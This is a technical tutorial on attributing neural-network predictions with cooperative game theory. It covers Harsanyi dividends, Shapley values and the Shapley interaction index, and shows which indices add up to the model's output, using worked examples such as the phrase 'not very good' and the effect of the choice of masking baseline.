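# Harsanyi dividends, the Shapley interaction index and the efficiency axiom: which interaction indices split a network's output into a sum

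## How a network's prediction becomes a cooperative game

An interaction index gives every group of players in a cooperative game a number that measures what the group does jointly. Such indices come from cooperative game theory, which studies how the proceeds of a joint venture depend on who takes part and how the participants might divide them. Lloyd Shapley proposed the field's best-known rule of division, the Shapley value, in the early 1950s. Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens extended it from single players to groups in 1999 as the Shapley interaction index. Machine-learning researchers now use both to explain single predictions of neural networks. They treat the input features, such as the words of a sentence or the patches of an image, as the players and the network's output as the proceeds.

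Interaction indices trace a prediction back to groups of inputs. Some of them, including the Harsanyi dividends (named after the economist John Harsanyi), sum over all groups to the network's output minus its output on an empty input. The Shapley interaction index lacks this property, even though it equals the Shapley value for single features and Shapley values do add up to this total. The difference between the indices follows from the definitions below, starting with that of the game.

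### Features, output and mask

A game returns a number for any set of players, but a network needs a complete input. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) points out that models are therefore not games by default. An analyst has to build a game from the network before applying any index.

The analyst first chooses the features, $N = \{1, \dots, n\}$. For text these could be tokens, words or whole phrases, and the choice affects the result. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) imagine a data set with features A and B, then add C, an exact copy of B. A model that takes all three features agrees on every real input with a model that takes only A and B and uses B in place of C. But the credit for A can differ between the three-player game and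 the two-player game, and the combined credit for B and C in the first can differ from the credit for B in the second.

The network's output must also be a single number. A classifier computes one score per class, the logit, and a softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses the logit of the class in question; with two classes, the log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities) serve the same purpose. Probabilities are awkward for studying interactions because they level off near 0 and 1. Suppose two features each add 2 to the log-odds, starting from 0, and have no joint effect. The probability rises from 0.50 to 0.88 with either feature but only to 0.98 with both, so the second feature appears to add much less once the first is present, an apparent interaction that comes entirely from the choice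 of scale.

The remaining decision is what absence means. Masking a feature means putting something else in its place so that the network can still run. Write $x$ for the input, $x_S$ for the part of it that belongs to the subset $S$, and $f$ for the scalar output. The simplest mask is a fixed baseline input $x'$:

$$v(S) = f(x_S,\, x'_{N \setminus S}).$$

For text, *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2020) suggests a zero embedding vector or an out-of-vocabulary word as the baseline. Baselines are easy to use but somewhat arbitrary. Chen and colleagues give the example of a linear model with a gender feature and an all-zeros baseline. A man's gender receives an attribution of 0 if "male" is encoded as 0, but −10 in an equivalent model that encodes "male" as 1.

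Marginal sampling averages over many replacements, which the analyst draws from the data without regard to the features that are present:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(x_S,\, X_{N \setminus S})\right].$$

Conditional sampling draws only replacements that fit the present features:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\right].$$

Sarpong and Commey note that the marginal and conditional versions agree only when the features are independent. They also call the marginal version "interventional", a word that *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) reserves for sampling that follows the causal structure of the data. Marginal sampling can break relations between features. In a data set described by Kumar and colleagues, the third feature is always the product of the first two, so marginal sampling runs the model on inputs unlike anything in its training data, where its behaviour may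 be close to meaningless. Conditional sampling avoids this problem but needs a separate distribution for each of the $2^n$ subsets. These distributions are typically unknown and the analyst must approximate them, as *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) acknowledges, though it treats the conditional version as the standard one.

After making these choices, the analyst runs the network on every subset $S$ of the features and records $v(S)$. This produces 8 values for three features and more than a million for twenty. The function $v$ is the game, and the subsets of features are the coalitions.

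*Explaining by Removing* (2020) finds this pattern in 26 existing explanation methods and reduces each to three choices: how to remove features, which model behaviour to record, and how to summarise the results. The first two choices determine $v$, and an interaction index is a way of making the third. Whether an index adds up can therefore be proved from its definition, for every game and whatever the mask. The mask still changes what the sum refers to, because $v(\varnothing)$ is the output at the baseline when the baseline is fixed, and the average output over the data with either kind of sampling.

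### A phrase of three words

*Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions* (Singh, Murdoch and Yu, 2018) illustrates its method with the phrase "not very good", where "very" strengthens "good" and "not" negates "very good". We can turn the same phrase into a game by using a network that outputs the log-odds that a phrase is positive and replacing each absent word with a neutral filler. We assume that three fillers in a row score 0. The scores below are invented, and they are whole numbers to keep the arithmetic short.

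| Words present | $v(S)$ |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| not | −2 |
| very | 0 |
| good | 6 |
| not, very | −2 |
| not, good | −6 |
| very, good | 8 |
| not, very, good | −1 |

"Good" alone scores 6. "Very" scores 0 alone but raises "good" from 6 to 8, and "not" lowers "good" from 6 to −6. The full phrase, "not very good", scores −1 because it is milder criticism than "not good". The amount to divide is $v(N) - v(\varnothing) = -1$.

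### Marginal contributions and discrete derivatives

The marginal contribution of feature $i$ to a coalition $T$ that does not contain it is the change in the score when $i$ joins:

$$\Delta_i v(T) = v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T).$$

For "good" this is 6 when no other word is present and −4 when "not" is already there. The difference between two such contributions measures a joint effect. For two features $i$ and $j$ outside $T$,

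$$\Delta_{ij} v(T) = \Delta_j v(T \cup \{i\}) - \Delta_j v(T).$$

The number is positive if the presence of $i$ raises the marginal contribution of $j$, negative if it lowers it, and zero if the two do not interact in the presence of $T$. For "not" and "good" with nothing else present, the result is $-4 - 6 = -10$. Negation is the standard example of an interaction in language. Dhamdhere and colleagues even say that a sentiment network needs fixing if it shows no detectable interaction between a negation and the word it modifies.

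Repeating the step gives the discrete derivative for a coalition $S$ of any size $s$ that shares no members with $T$. It adds and subtracts the scores that result from leaving out each possible set $R$ of members of $S$:

$$\Delta_S v(T) = \sum_{R \subseteq S} (-1)^{|R|}\, v\bigl((S \setminus R) \cup T\bigr).$$

Equivalently, for any $i$ in $S$, the discrete derivative of $S$ is the discrete derivative of the other members when $i$ is present minus that derivative when $i$ is absent. When "very" is present, the joint effect of "not" and "good" is $-1 + 2 - 8 + 0 = -7$, compared with $-10$ when it is absent. The difference, 3, is the discrete derivative of all three words at the empty set. A pair therefore has a joint effect for each context, and an index that gives the pair one number must use a single context or average over several. Much of the difference among interaction indices comes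 from how they take that average.

Some games contain one joint effect and nothing else. The unanimity game for a non-empty set $T$ is

$$u_T(S) = 1 \text{ if } T \subseteq S, \quad \text{and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

The unanimity game on $T$ has value 1 when every member of $T$ is present and 0 otherwise. When $T$ has two or more members, this game is a pure interaction. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, recall the classical result that every game is a weighted sum of unanimity games, plus a constant term for $v(\varnothing)$. The weights are the Harsanyi dividends.

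### The Shapley value

Add the features one at a time in some order, and credit each with its marginal contribution at the moment it arrives. The Shapley value $\phi_i$ is the average of that credit over all $n!$ orders. Since many orders share the same set of predecessors, one can collect terms and write

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

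Three words have six orders:

| Order of arrival | not | very | good | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not, very, good | −2 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| not, good, very | −2 | 5 | −4 | −1 |
| very, not, good | −2 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| very, good, not | −9 | 0 | 8 | −1 |
| good, not, very | −12 | 5 | 6 | −1 |
| good, very, not | −9 | 2 | 6 | −1 |
| Average | −6 | 2 | 3 | −1 |

Each row sums to −1 because each contribution starts from the score where the previous one ended, so the intermediate scores cancel and leave $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$. The averages therefore also sum to −1.

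This rule is the only way to assign values to features that satisfies four axioms. Linearity requires that the values of a weighted sum of games equal the same weighted sum of the games' values. The dummy axiom requires that a feature receive zero if its marginal contribution to every coalition is zero. Symmetry requires that two features receive equal values if they make equal marginal contributions to every coalition containing neither of them. Efficiency requires that the values sum to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$.

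Unanimity games show why no other rule satisfies the axioms. In $u_T$, every feature outside $T$ is a dummy and gets 0, the members of $T$ are symmetric and get equal amounts, and efficiency makes those amounts sum to 1, so each member gets $1/|T|$. Every game is a weighted sum of unanimity games, so linearity determines each feature's share in every game.

The argument needs the efficiency axiom. The Banzhaf value, a related measure from the study of voting power, averages a feature's marginal contributions with equal weight on every subset. It satisfies the other three axioms, but it gives the three words −6.25, 1.75 and 2.75, which sum to −1.75 and so do not divide −1 among the words.

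The axioms apply to the game $v$, whose properties can differ from those of the network $f$. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives the example of a model that computes $y^2$ and ignores its other input $x$. Under conditional masking, for a rare input where $x = y = 5$, the Shapley values of $x$ and $y$ are both about 11, because observing either input reveals the other. This doesn't violate the dummy axiom, because $x$ is not a dummy in $v$ even though $f$ ignores it.

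### Why one number per feature is not enough

The Shapley value of 3 for "good" is the average of 1, −4, 1, 8, 6 and 6, but it doesn't show how much those numbers vary. In a second game, each word adds its Shapley value whatever other words are present, so "not" adds −6, "very" adds 2 and "good" adds 3. The full phrase still scores −1 and the three Shapley values are unchanged, but every joint effect is zero. "Not good" now scores −3 instead of −6, and "good" alone scores 3 instead of 6. The Shapley values alone are therefore not enough to tell which game describes the network.

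As in a unanimity game, the Shapley value divides the value that a set of features creates jointly into equal shares, then combines each feature's share with what it contributes alone (*InstaSHAP*, 2025). *Shapley Sets* (2023) gives the example $f = X_1 + 2X_2X_3$ at the point $(1,1,1)$, with independent features of mean zero. All three Shapley values equal 1, although the first feature contributes its 1 alone and the other two share a joint 2 that they create only when both are present.

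Two papers appear to disagree about whether Shapley values account for interactions. *Explaining by Removing* says they account for complex interactions, whereas *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (2024), a study of language models, says they don't account for interacting effects between coalitions. The first claim is right in the sense that interactions enter the average that gives each Shapley value. But you can't recover the interactions from the Shapley values alone. With three features, the non-empty coalitions have seven scores, measured relative to the empty coalition, that can vary independently, and averaging reduces them to three Shapley values.

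### Two meanings of "efficiency"

The natural remedy is to give numbers to groups of features as well as to single features. Which indices then supply single-feature and group terms that add up to the output? A useful index must also measure joint effects, because terms can have the right total without showing them. One could keep the Shapley values −6, 2 and 3 and give every group 0, or give the whole phrase −1 and everything else 0. Both choices give the right total, but neither shows the joint effect of −10 between "not" and "good".

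For the Shapley value, adding up is a condition on $n$ numbers, and the clearest name for it is efficiency for values:

$$\sum_{i \in N} \phi_i(v) = v(N) - v(\varnothing).$$

For an index $I$ that gives numbers to all coalitions up to some largest size $k$, the explanation order, the corresponding condition covers the groups too:

$$\sum_{\substack{S \subseteq N \\ 1 \le |S| \le k}} I(S) = v(N) - v(\varnothing).$$

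Tsai and colleagues call this interaction efficiency. Dhamdhere and colleagues use "efficiency" for both this and the single-feature condition, so a claim that an index "is efficient" can mean either. Sarpong and Commey call the single-feature condition "completeness". The two conditions are the same at $k = 1$ but differ from $k = 2$ onwards, where the Shapley interaction index's single-feature terms satisfy the single-feature condition but the index does not satisfy interaction efficiency.

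## Harsanyi dividends split the output exactly over subsets of features

The Harsanyi dividend of a coalition is the part of its score that its smaller subsets do not account for. Dividends satisfy interaction efficiency when every coalition receives one. They also meet a much stronger condition, because the dividends of the coalitions within any subset of the features, including the full set, add up to that subset's score.

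### Origins in bargaining theory

John Harsanyi introduced the dividend in a 1959 paper, according to *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values* (Dehez, 2015). He later used it in *A simplified bargaining model for the n-person cooperative game* (Harsanyi, 1963) for games in which players cannot freely transfer their gains to one another.

Besner (2022) explains in *The grand dividends value* that each player in the bargaining model belongs at the same time to every coalition that could include it, which Harsanyi called a syndicate. Each syndicate guarantees its members a payment, the dividend, on top of what they receive from their other syndicates. The dividend can be negative, in which case the members share a loss.

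In economics, letting a player belong to several coalitions at once is a substantive assumption. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded game theory, had assumed that a player joins only one. Besner objects to Harsanyi's model for goods that several ventures can use at once, such as patents. In his example, a company earns 4 alone, and the Shapley value gives it 9 in a venture of three. In two separate two-company ventures it would get 5 and 6, a total of 11, because it could use its own patents in both and its stand-alone 4 would count twice. This problem doesn't arise for a network's input, because when all the words of a phrase are present, every subset of them is present too, and each subset contributes once.

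The same formula appears in other fields under other names. *Equivalent Representations of Set Functions*, by Grabisch, Marichal and Roubens, lists the main ones. In combinatorics, the dividends are the Möbius transform of $v$, which Gian-Carlo Rota studied in 1964. In Glenn Shafer's 1976 theory of evidence, $v(S)$ corresponds to the degree of belief that the truth lies in the set $S$, and the dividends correspond to the masses of evidence that support each set directly. Belief in a set is the total mass on its subsets. Shafer's theory requires masses to be nonnegative, but a network's dividends are often negative.

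### Definition and example

The recursive definition starts from the empty coalition. Game theorists normally set $v(\varnothing) = 0$, but a network has some output even when every feature is masked, so we keep that output as a term of its own:

$$a(\varnothing) = v(\varnothing), \qquad a(S) = v(S) - \sum_{T \subsetneq S} a(T).$$

For one, two and three features this gives

$$a(i) = v(i) - v(\varnothing),$$

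$$a(ij) = v(ij) - v(i) - v(j) + v(\varnothing),$$

$$a(ijk) = v(ijk) - v(ij) - v(ik) - v(jk) + v(i) + v(j) + v(k) - v(\varnothing).$$

The signs alternate with the size of the subset, and the general formula is

$$a(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{s-t}\, v(T),$$

where $s$ and $t$ are the sizes of $S$ and $T$. This is the discrete derivative $\Delta_S v(\varnothing)$, the joint effect of the features in $S$ when no other feature is present.

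The scores for "not very good" give the following dividends. The third column is the sum of the dividends of all smaller subsets, which the recursion subtracts.

| Coalition $S$ | $v(S)$ | Already accounted for | $a(S)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| not | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| very | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| good | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| not, very | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| not, good | −6 | 4 | −10 |
| very, good | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| not, very, good | −1 | −4 | 3 |

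The seven dividends sum to −1, the amount to divide. "Not" and "very" have no joint effect without "good", and the −10 for "not" and "good" is the joint effect found earlier. The dividends of the single words and pairs sum to −4, so the three-word dividend is +3, which brings the total to the phrase's actual score of −1.

### Why the dividends sum to the score of every subset

The claim to prove is

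$$v(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} a(T) \qquad \text{for every } S \subseteq N.$$

With the recursive definition this is immediate, since moving the sum to the other side gives the definition back. It remains to show that the alternating sum gives the same numbers. Substitute it for $a(T)$ and collect everything that multiplies the same score $v(L)$:

$$\sum_{T \subseteq S} a(T) = \sum_{T \subseteq S}\, \sum_{L \subseteq T} (-1)^{t-l}\, v(L) = \sum_{L \subseteq S} v(L) \sum_{L \subseteq T \subseteq S} (-1)^{t-l}.$$

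The sets $T$ between $L$ and $S$ consist of $L$ plus $j$ of the remaining $s - l$ features, and there are $\binom{s-l}{j}$ ways to choose them. The inner sum is therefore

$$\sum_{j=0}^{s-l} \binom{s-l}{j} (-1)^j = (1-1)^{s-l},$$

which is 0 when $L$ is smaller than $S$ and 1 when $L = S$. Only $v(S)$ remains.

Conversely, if numbers assigned to the coalitions sum to $v(S)$ over the subsets of every coalition $S$, they must be the dividends, because the recursion determines each number in turn, starting from the smallest coalition. Gevaert and Saeys (2024), in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, point out that authors usually present this result, the inclusion-exclusion principle, as a one-way implication, although it holds in both directions.

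Interaction efficiency at explanation order $n$ is the case $S = N$, with $a(\varnothing)$ moved to the left. The dividends satisfy $2^n$ such equations, one for each subset $S$. If we give −1 to the whole phrase and 0 to everything else, the total is right, but the implied score for "very good" is 0 instead of 8. The dividends give $0 + 6 + 2 = 8$. By the converse, any other index that assigns numbers to all coalitions has the wrong sum for at least one subset, even if its total for the full input is right.

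### Dividends as coordinates

In terms of unanimity games, the same equation reads

$$v = v(\varnothing) + \sum_{\varnothing \neq T \subseteq N} a(T)\, u_T.$$

The unanimity games form a basis for the games with $v(\varnothing) = 0$, a result Dehez credits to Shapley's 1953 paper, and the dividends are the coordinates of $v$ in that basis. There are $2^n - 1$ unanimity games, as many as there are free scores, so the dividends keep all the information in $v$ without redundancy. Dividends isolate pure interactions in the sense that the unanimity game $u_T$ has a dividend of 1 for $T$ and 0 for every other coalition.

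A polynomial makes the coordinates easier to read. Let $z_i$ be 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 if it is masked. The example is then

$$v = -2z_{\text{not}} + 6z_{\text{good}} - 10z_{\text{not}}z_{\text{good}} + 2z_{\text{very}}z_{\text{good}} + 3z_{\text{not}}z_{\text{very}}z_{\text{good}}.$$

Each product is a logical AND, because it is 1 only if all its features are present. A feature has no effect in any context exactly when the dividend of every subset that contains it is zero. "Very" has a zero coefficient on its own and with "not", but it still affects the output through the last two terms.

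The dividends also determine the joint effect of a coalition in any other context. For $T$ disjoint from $S$, Grabisch and colleagues give the formula

$$\Delta_S v(T) = \sum_{L \subseteq T} a(S \cup L).$$

With "very" present, the joint effect of "not" and "good" is $-10 + 3 = -7$, which matches the number we found earlier from the scores. The pair's dividend is only their joint effect in the empty context.

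Dividends belong to a wider family, the cardinal-probabilistic indices. Each index in this family averages the discrete derivatives of a coalition over contexts, with non-negative weights that sum to 1 and depend only on set sizes. Fujimoto, Kojadinovic and Marichal, in *Axiomatic characterizations of probabilistic and cardinal-probabilistic interaction indices*, show that dividends put all the weight on the empty context. They also describe the co-Möbius transform, which puts all the weight on the context where every other feature is present. It gives −9, 5 and 1 for the three words; 3 ("not", "very"), −7 ("not", "good") and 5 ("very", "good") for the pairs; and 3 for the whole phrase. These numbers sum to 1 instead of −1, so an index can belong to the family without adding up to the right total. Dividends give each larger coalition only what its subsets have not already accounted for, whereas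 the co-Möbius transform counts the three-word effect of 3 in all seven numbers.

### The Shapley value as an equal split

Harsanyi's result was that the Shapley value divides every dividend equally among the members of its coalition:

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{a(T)}{|T|}.$$

This follows by linearity from the equal shares of $1/|T|$ that the members of $T$ receive in the unanimity game $u_T$. For the three words,

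$$\phi_{\text{not}} = -2 + \tfrac{0}{2} - \tfrac{10}{2} + \tfrac{3}{3} = -6,$$

$$\phi_{\text{very}} = 0 + \tfrac{0}{2} + \tfrac{2}{2} + \tfrac{3}{3} = 2,$$

$$\phi_{\text{good}} = 6 - \tfrac{10}{2} + \tfrac{2}{2} + \tfrac{3}{3} = 3.$$

These agree with the averages over the six orders of arrival. When features arrive one at a time, each dividend enters the score when the last member of its coalition arrives, and that member gets all of it. In the order "good", "not", "very", "good" contributes 6, "not" contributes −12 (its own −2 and the −10 it shares with "good"), and "very" contributes 5 (dividends of 2 and 3). Each member of a coalition arrives last equally often over all orders, so averaging splits the coalition's dividend equally among its members.

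To be efficient, a value thus needs only to distribute every dividend in full, once. The equal shares come from the symmetry axiom, and Dehez surveys what happens without it. The payoffs from all possible ways of distributing the dividends form the Harsanyi set, which contains every allocation obtained by averaging marginal contributions over player orders, whatever probabilities the orders have.

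The same accounting shows where some other attribution methods go wrong. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2023) rewrites fourteen methods as different ways of allocating individual and joint effects to features. Its toy network recognises a study room with the function $3x_{\text{book}} + 2x_{\text{desk}}x_{\text{lamp}}x_{\text{book}}$, where each variable is 1 if the object is present. The output with all three objects is 5. The Shapley value gives the book $3 + \tfrac{2}{3}$. Occlusion, which masks one feature at a time and records the drop in output, gives the book 5, the whole individual effect of 3 plus the whole joint effect of 2. It also gives the desk and the lamp 2 each, so its total is 9 because it counts the joint effect three times. For "not very good", occlusion gives −9, 5 and 1, a total of −3.

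### The number of terms and the effect of noise

An exact split over subsets requires a term for every subset, up to $2^n$ of them, and calculating them all requires the network's output on as many masked inputs. If an analyst reports only the dividends of the single words and pairs in the example, the total is −4, which leaves out the whole phrase's dividend of 3. At an explanation order below $n$, dividends satisfy interaction efficiency only if the omitted ones sum to zero.

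Large coalitions bring a statistical problem as well. A dividend for $s$ features adds and subtracts $2^s$ scores, each with a coefficient of 1 or −1. Suppose each score carries an independent error with standard deviation $\sigma$, as it may when the analyst estimates $v(S)$ from a sample of replacement values. The variances add whatever the signs, so the standard deviation of the dividend is

$$2^{s/2}\,\sigma.$$

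This standard deviation is about $2.8\sigma$ for three features, $32\sigma$ for ten and $1{,}024\sigma$ for twenty. The Shapley value of one word in the three-word game has a standard deviation of only about $0.75\sigma$, because it averages marginal contributions. The three-word dividend in the example is 3, and errors of 0.4 in each of the eight scores could make it negative, since they would shift it by 3.2 if they all had unfavourable signs. Checking the total doesn't reveal the error, because dividends from noisy scores still sum exactly to the noisy scores.

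With a fixed baseline and a deterministic network there is no sampling error, but irregularities in the network's response to masked inputs spread through the dividends in the same way. A small irregularity on one unusual masked input enters the dividend of every coalition that contains all the features left unmasked in that input.

### The same function with different baselines

The sum is exact for any mask, but the terms can change completely. Take the function $f = x_1 x_2$ at the input $(1,1)$ and mask each feature with the same baseline value:

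| Baseline | $v(\varnothing)$ | $a(1)$ | $a(2)$ | $a(1,2)$ | Sum of the three dividends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a baseline of 0, the function is a pure interaction. With a baseline of 0.5, it has two individual effects and a joint effect, all of equal size. With a baseline of 1, the baseline equals the input, so masking changes nothing and every non-empty subset has a dividend of zero. For each baseline, the dividends of the non-empty subsets sum to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$.

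The reason is visible if we write each feature as its baseline plus a deviation from it:

$$x_1x_2 = b_1b_2 + b_2(x_1 - b_1) + b_1(x_2 - b_2) + (x_1 - b_1)(x_2 - b_2).$$

The four terms are $v(\varnothing)$ and the three dividends. Deng and colleagues extend this to networks through the Taylor series, which expresses a smooth function as a sum of powers of the deviations from a chosen point. In the expansion around the baseline, the dividend of $S$ is the sum of all Taylor terms that involve exactly the features in $S$. Masking a feature sets its deviation to zero and removes every term that contains it, so the remaining terms sum to $v(T)$ for each set $T$ of present features. The groups of terms are therefore the dividends, by the converse proved above. Many networks use ReLU units, which have no derivative at their kink, so Deng and colleagues analyze a smooth approximation, the softplus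 function, as a guide to those networks.

An unsuitable baseline can reverse the sign of an attribution. Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, consider $f = w(x_p - 2)(x_q - 3)$ at $x_p = 3$, $x_q = 4$. With baselines of 2 and 3, masking either feature makes the product zero, so the only nonzero dividend is $w$ for the pair, and each feature has a Shapley value of $w/2$. With a baseline of 1 for both features, the output with both masked is $2w$, and the dividends are $-4w$ for $p$, $-3w$ for $q$ and $6w$ for the pair. These four terms still sum to $w$, but the Shapley values are $-w$ for $p$ and 0 for $q$.

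Ren and colleagues prove that, for a product of this kind, one dividend can become as many as $2^m$ when $m$ baselines fail to make their factors zero. Each resulting coalition contains every feature whose baseline does make its factor zero, plus any subset of the other features. For example, a product of five factors with three baselines that fail produces one coalition of two features, three coalitions of three, three coalitions of four and one coalition of five. The additional terms are all smaller than the original interaction.

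### Functional decomposition

Dividends describe one input at a time. If the input varies while the masking rule stays the same, each dividend becomes a function, and together these functions decompose the model:

$$f(x) = \sum_{S \subseteq N} g_S(x).$$

Let $P_T f$ be the function that remains after removing the features in $T$. The component for $S$ has the same alternating form as a dividend,

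$$g_S = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{s-t}\, P_{N \setminus T} f,$$

and its value at a particular input is the dividend of $S$ there. Different ways of removing features give different decompositions. A fixed baseline gives what statisticians call an anchored decomposition. Averaging over independent features gives functional ANOVA, the functional form of the analysis of variance.

For $f = x_1x_2$ with independent features spread uniformly between 0 and 1, the functional ANOVA components are

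$$g_\varnothing = \tfrac14, \quad g_1 = \tfrac12\left(x_1 - \tfrac12\right), \quad g_2 = \tfrac12\left(x_2 - \tfrac12\right), \quad g_{12} = \left(x_1 - \tfrac12\right)\left(x_2 - \tfrac12\right).$$

At $(1,1)$ each equals 0.25, as with a baseline of 0.5. The two methods agree here because the function is linear in each feature separately. Functional ANOVA also splits the variance of the output, because the components are uncorrelated. The variances of $g_1$, $g_2$ and $g_{12}$ are 3/144, 3/144 and 1/144, which sum to the total of 7/144. The interaction accounts for a seventh of the variance over all inputs, even though at $(1,1)$ it is as large as each individual effect.

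Gevaert and Saeys generalise the construction to any rule for removing features, including retraining the model without them. They prove that every valid additive decomposition of a function arises from some removal rule, so choosing a removal rule amounts to choosing a decomposition. They also prove that any attribution method which takes weighted sums of the model's behaviour under removal is a value or interaction index for some cooperative game, up to a constant, even if the method was not designed with a game in mind.

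Dependence between features makes the decision harder. Gevaert and Saeys use the function $x_1 + x_2$, with correlated normal features, to show that conditional masking can report an interaction in a purely additive model. If both features have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $\rho$, then observing $x_1$ alone gives an expected output of $(1+\rho)x_1$, since $x_1$ also carries information about $x_2$. The dividend of the pair is

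$$x_1 + x_2 - (1+\rho)x_1 - (1+\rho)x_2 = -\rho(x_1 + x_2).$$

At $(1,1)$ with $\rho = 0.5$, each single feature has a dividend of 1.5 and the pair has a dividend of −1. The negative dividend corrects for information that the two features share. It counts as an interaction in the game $v$ even though the model only adds its inputs.

### Learning a baseline from the dividends

Ren and colleagues use growth in the number of terms as a criterion for choosing the baseline. They argue that a good baseline removes the joint effects of a masked feature without creating new ones. Suppose a network recognises a bird's head from its forehead, eyes and beak together. If an analyst blurs the forehead to mask it, part of the pattern may survive and appear as a dividend for the eyes and beak alone. Black patches may instead create a new joint effect, because several in a row can look like a line. Ren and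 colleagues call the dividends "causal effects", but their causal model relates the presence of features to the network's output and does not describe causes in the world.

They choose the baseline to minimise the number of dividends above a small threshold, summed over many inputs. This criterion suits networks whose outputs depend on a few large dividends, which they report is usually the case. Counting the dividends directly takes too much computation for images, so they use an approximation. Unsuitable baselines create dividends for smaller coalitions, so they adjust the baseline by gradient descent, with a penalty on marginal contributions to small coalitions. These contributions contain only dividends of small coalitions.

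To compare masks, the team took 20 images each from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). They masked random patches, summed the absolute dividends of the masked image, subtracted the same sum for white noise, and divided the result by the sum for the original image. A lower ratio means masking removed more of the original effects and introduced fewer new ones.

| Data set | Zero | Mean | Blur | Conditional | Learned |
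|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.17 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.12 |

Of the four conventional masks, the mean value has the lowest ratio on MNIST and the highest on CIFAR-10, so none is best on both data sets. The learned baseline's lower ratios are weaker evidence than they look, because its training minimises a closely related quantity.

Functions with a known answer provide a stricter test. On 100 synthetic functions whose suitable baselines were 0 or 1, the method found the right baseline for 98 to 99 per cent of the variables, whether it started from 0, 0.5 or 1. On functions from earlier research, it did so for 87 to 92 per cent. On a further set of synthetic functions, all the resulting Shapley values were correct, compared with 34 to 83 per cent for the alternatives. But the correct answers in these tests follow from the same principle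 of using the fewest terms, so the tests show that the method finds the simplest baseline without establishing whether that baseline is the right one.

The evidence from real data is weaker. On census data, the learned baseline gave a person's occupation more influence on predicted income than marital status, which Ren and colleagues call "somewhat consistent with our life experience". They also started from adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to fool a network, and checked whether the learned baseline moved back towards the original image. Its distance from the original fell from 2.33 to 0.43 for one network on MNIST, but only from 1.19 to 1.11 for the network they tried on CIFAR-10.

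Simplicity can't be the only criterion for choosing a baseline. For a single input, the baseline with the fewest nonzero dividends is the input itself, which makes the dividend of every non-empty subset zero and explains nothing. Summing over many inputs that must share a baseline avoids this, but it doesn't settle what a feature's absence should mean. One of the synthetic functions contains the term $-1.98\,x_6(x_4 - 0.94)$, and both features equal 1. With baselines of 0 for $x_6$ and 0.94 for $x_4$, the Shapley value of $x_6$ is −0.06, which Ren and colleagues consider correct because its coefficient is negative. With baselines of 0 for both, it is 0.87. That value is right if 0 is an ordinary value of $x_4$ that a user wants to compare with, because raising $x_6$ increases the output when $x_4$ is 0.

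## The Grabisch and Roubens axioms and the Shapley interaction index

A dividend measures the joint effect of a group when every other feature is absent. The Shapley interaction index (SII) averages the joint effect over all contexts, as the Shapley value averages a single feature's marginal contributions. "Not" and "good" have a joint effect of −10 without "very" and −7 with it, so their SII is −8.5.

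### An index for complements and duplicates

The index began with pairs. Fujimoto and colleagues trace it to the game theorist Guillermo Owen. In *Multilinear Extensions of Games* (1972), he defined a version for superadditive games, in which two separate coalitions never lose by joining:

$$I(ij) = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{t!\,(n-t-2)!}{(n-1)!}\, \Delta_{ij} v(T).$$

The weights give each context size the same total, divided equally among the contexts of that size. Murofushi and Soneda rediscovered the formula in 1993, starting from multiattribute utility theory, which studies choices between options that differ in several respects. According to Marichal and Roubens in *The Chaining Interaction Index among Players in Cooperative Games*, they interpreted it as the average value added by putting $i$ and $j$ together. Grabisch extended it to coalitions of any size in 1997,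 and he and Roubens derived it from axioms in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players* (1999). They wrote that, as far as they knew, nobody had considered interaction in cooperative game theory before, although their reference list includes Owen's 1972 paper.

Murofushi, Soneda and Grabisch wanted to know whether the criteria in a decision complement or duplicate each other; they weren't trying to split a total. In his 1996 review, *The application of fuzzy integrals in Multicriteria Decision Making*, Grabisch gives the example of a school that weights mathematics, physics and literature 3:3:2. Student A has marks of 18, 16 and 10 out of 20, and student C has 14, 15 and 15. The weighted average puts A ahead, by 15.25 to 14.6, even though the school prefers students without a weak subject. Students who are good at mathematics are usually good at physics too, so the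 average rewards much the same ability twice.

Grabisch addresses this by giving a weight to every group of subjects, which makes the subjects players in a game. The last column gives the Shapley interaction index (SII) of that game.

| Subjects | Weight of the group | SII |
|---|---|---|
| mathematics | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| physics | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| literature | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| mathematics, physics | 0.50 | −0.45 |
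| mathematics, literature | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| physics, literature | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| all three | 1.00 | −0.10 |

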